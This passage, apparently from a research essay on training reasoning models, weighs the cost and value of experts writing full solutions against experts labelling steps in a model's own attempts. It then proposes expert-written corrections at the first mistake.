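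The cost of marking relative to writing depends on how quickly experts can read. If an expert needed two and a half hours to write one solution but only 15 minutes to mark a ten-step attempt, the same money would buy either one demonstration or 100 step labels. Longer traces would reduce marking's advantage. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated the mental demand of reading R1's traces at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the short correct ones. The questions in that study were much easier than a legal or medical case.

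A fair comparison of expert solutions with expert labels on the model's own attempts would spend the same budget on each and test the resulting models on problems that neither set contains. The result would probably depend on how good the model already is. Labels can make the right step more common if the model already writes it in, say, one attempt out of ten. But on a problem where the model never writes that step, an expert can mark every attempt wrong without showing the model what to do instead. An expert's solution is most valuable for such problems, as the results for DAIL and InT suggested.

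The expert could do both by marking the first mistake and writing the step that should replace it. This would be InT with an expert writing the corrections instead of a model, and the expert would need to write only a line or two per attempt. The wording might still be unlike the model's, but it would follow the model's own text and supply the missing idea where the attempt went wrong.
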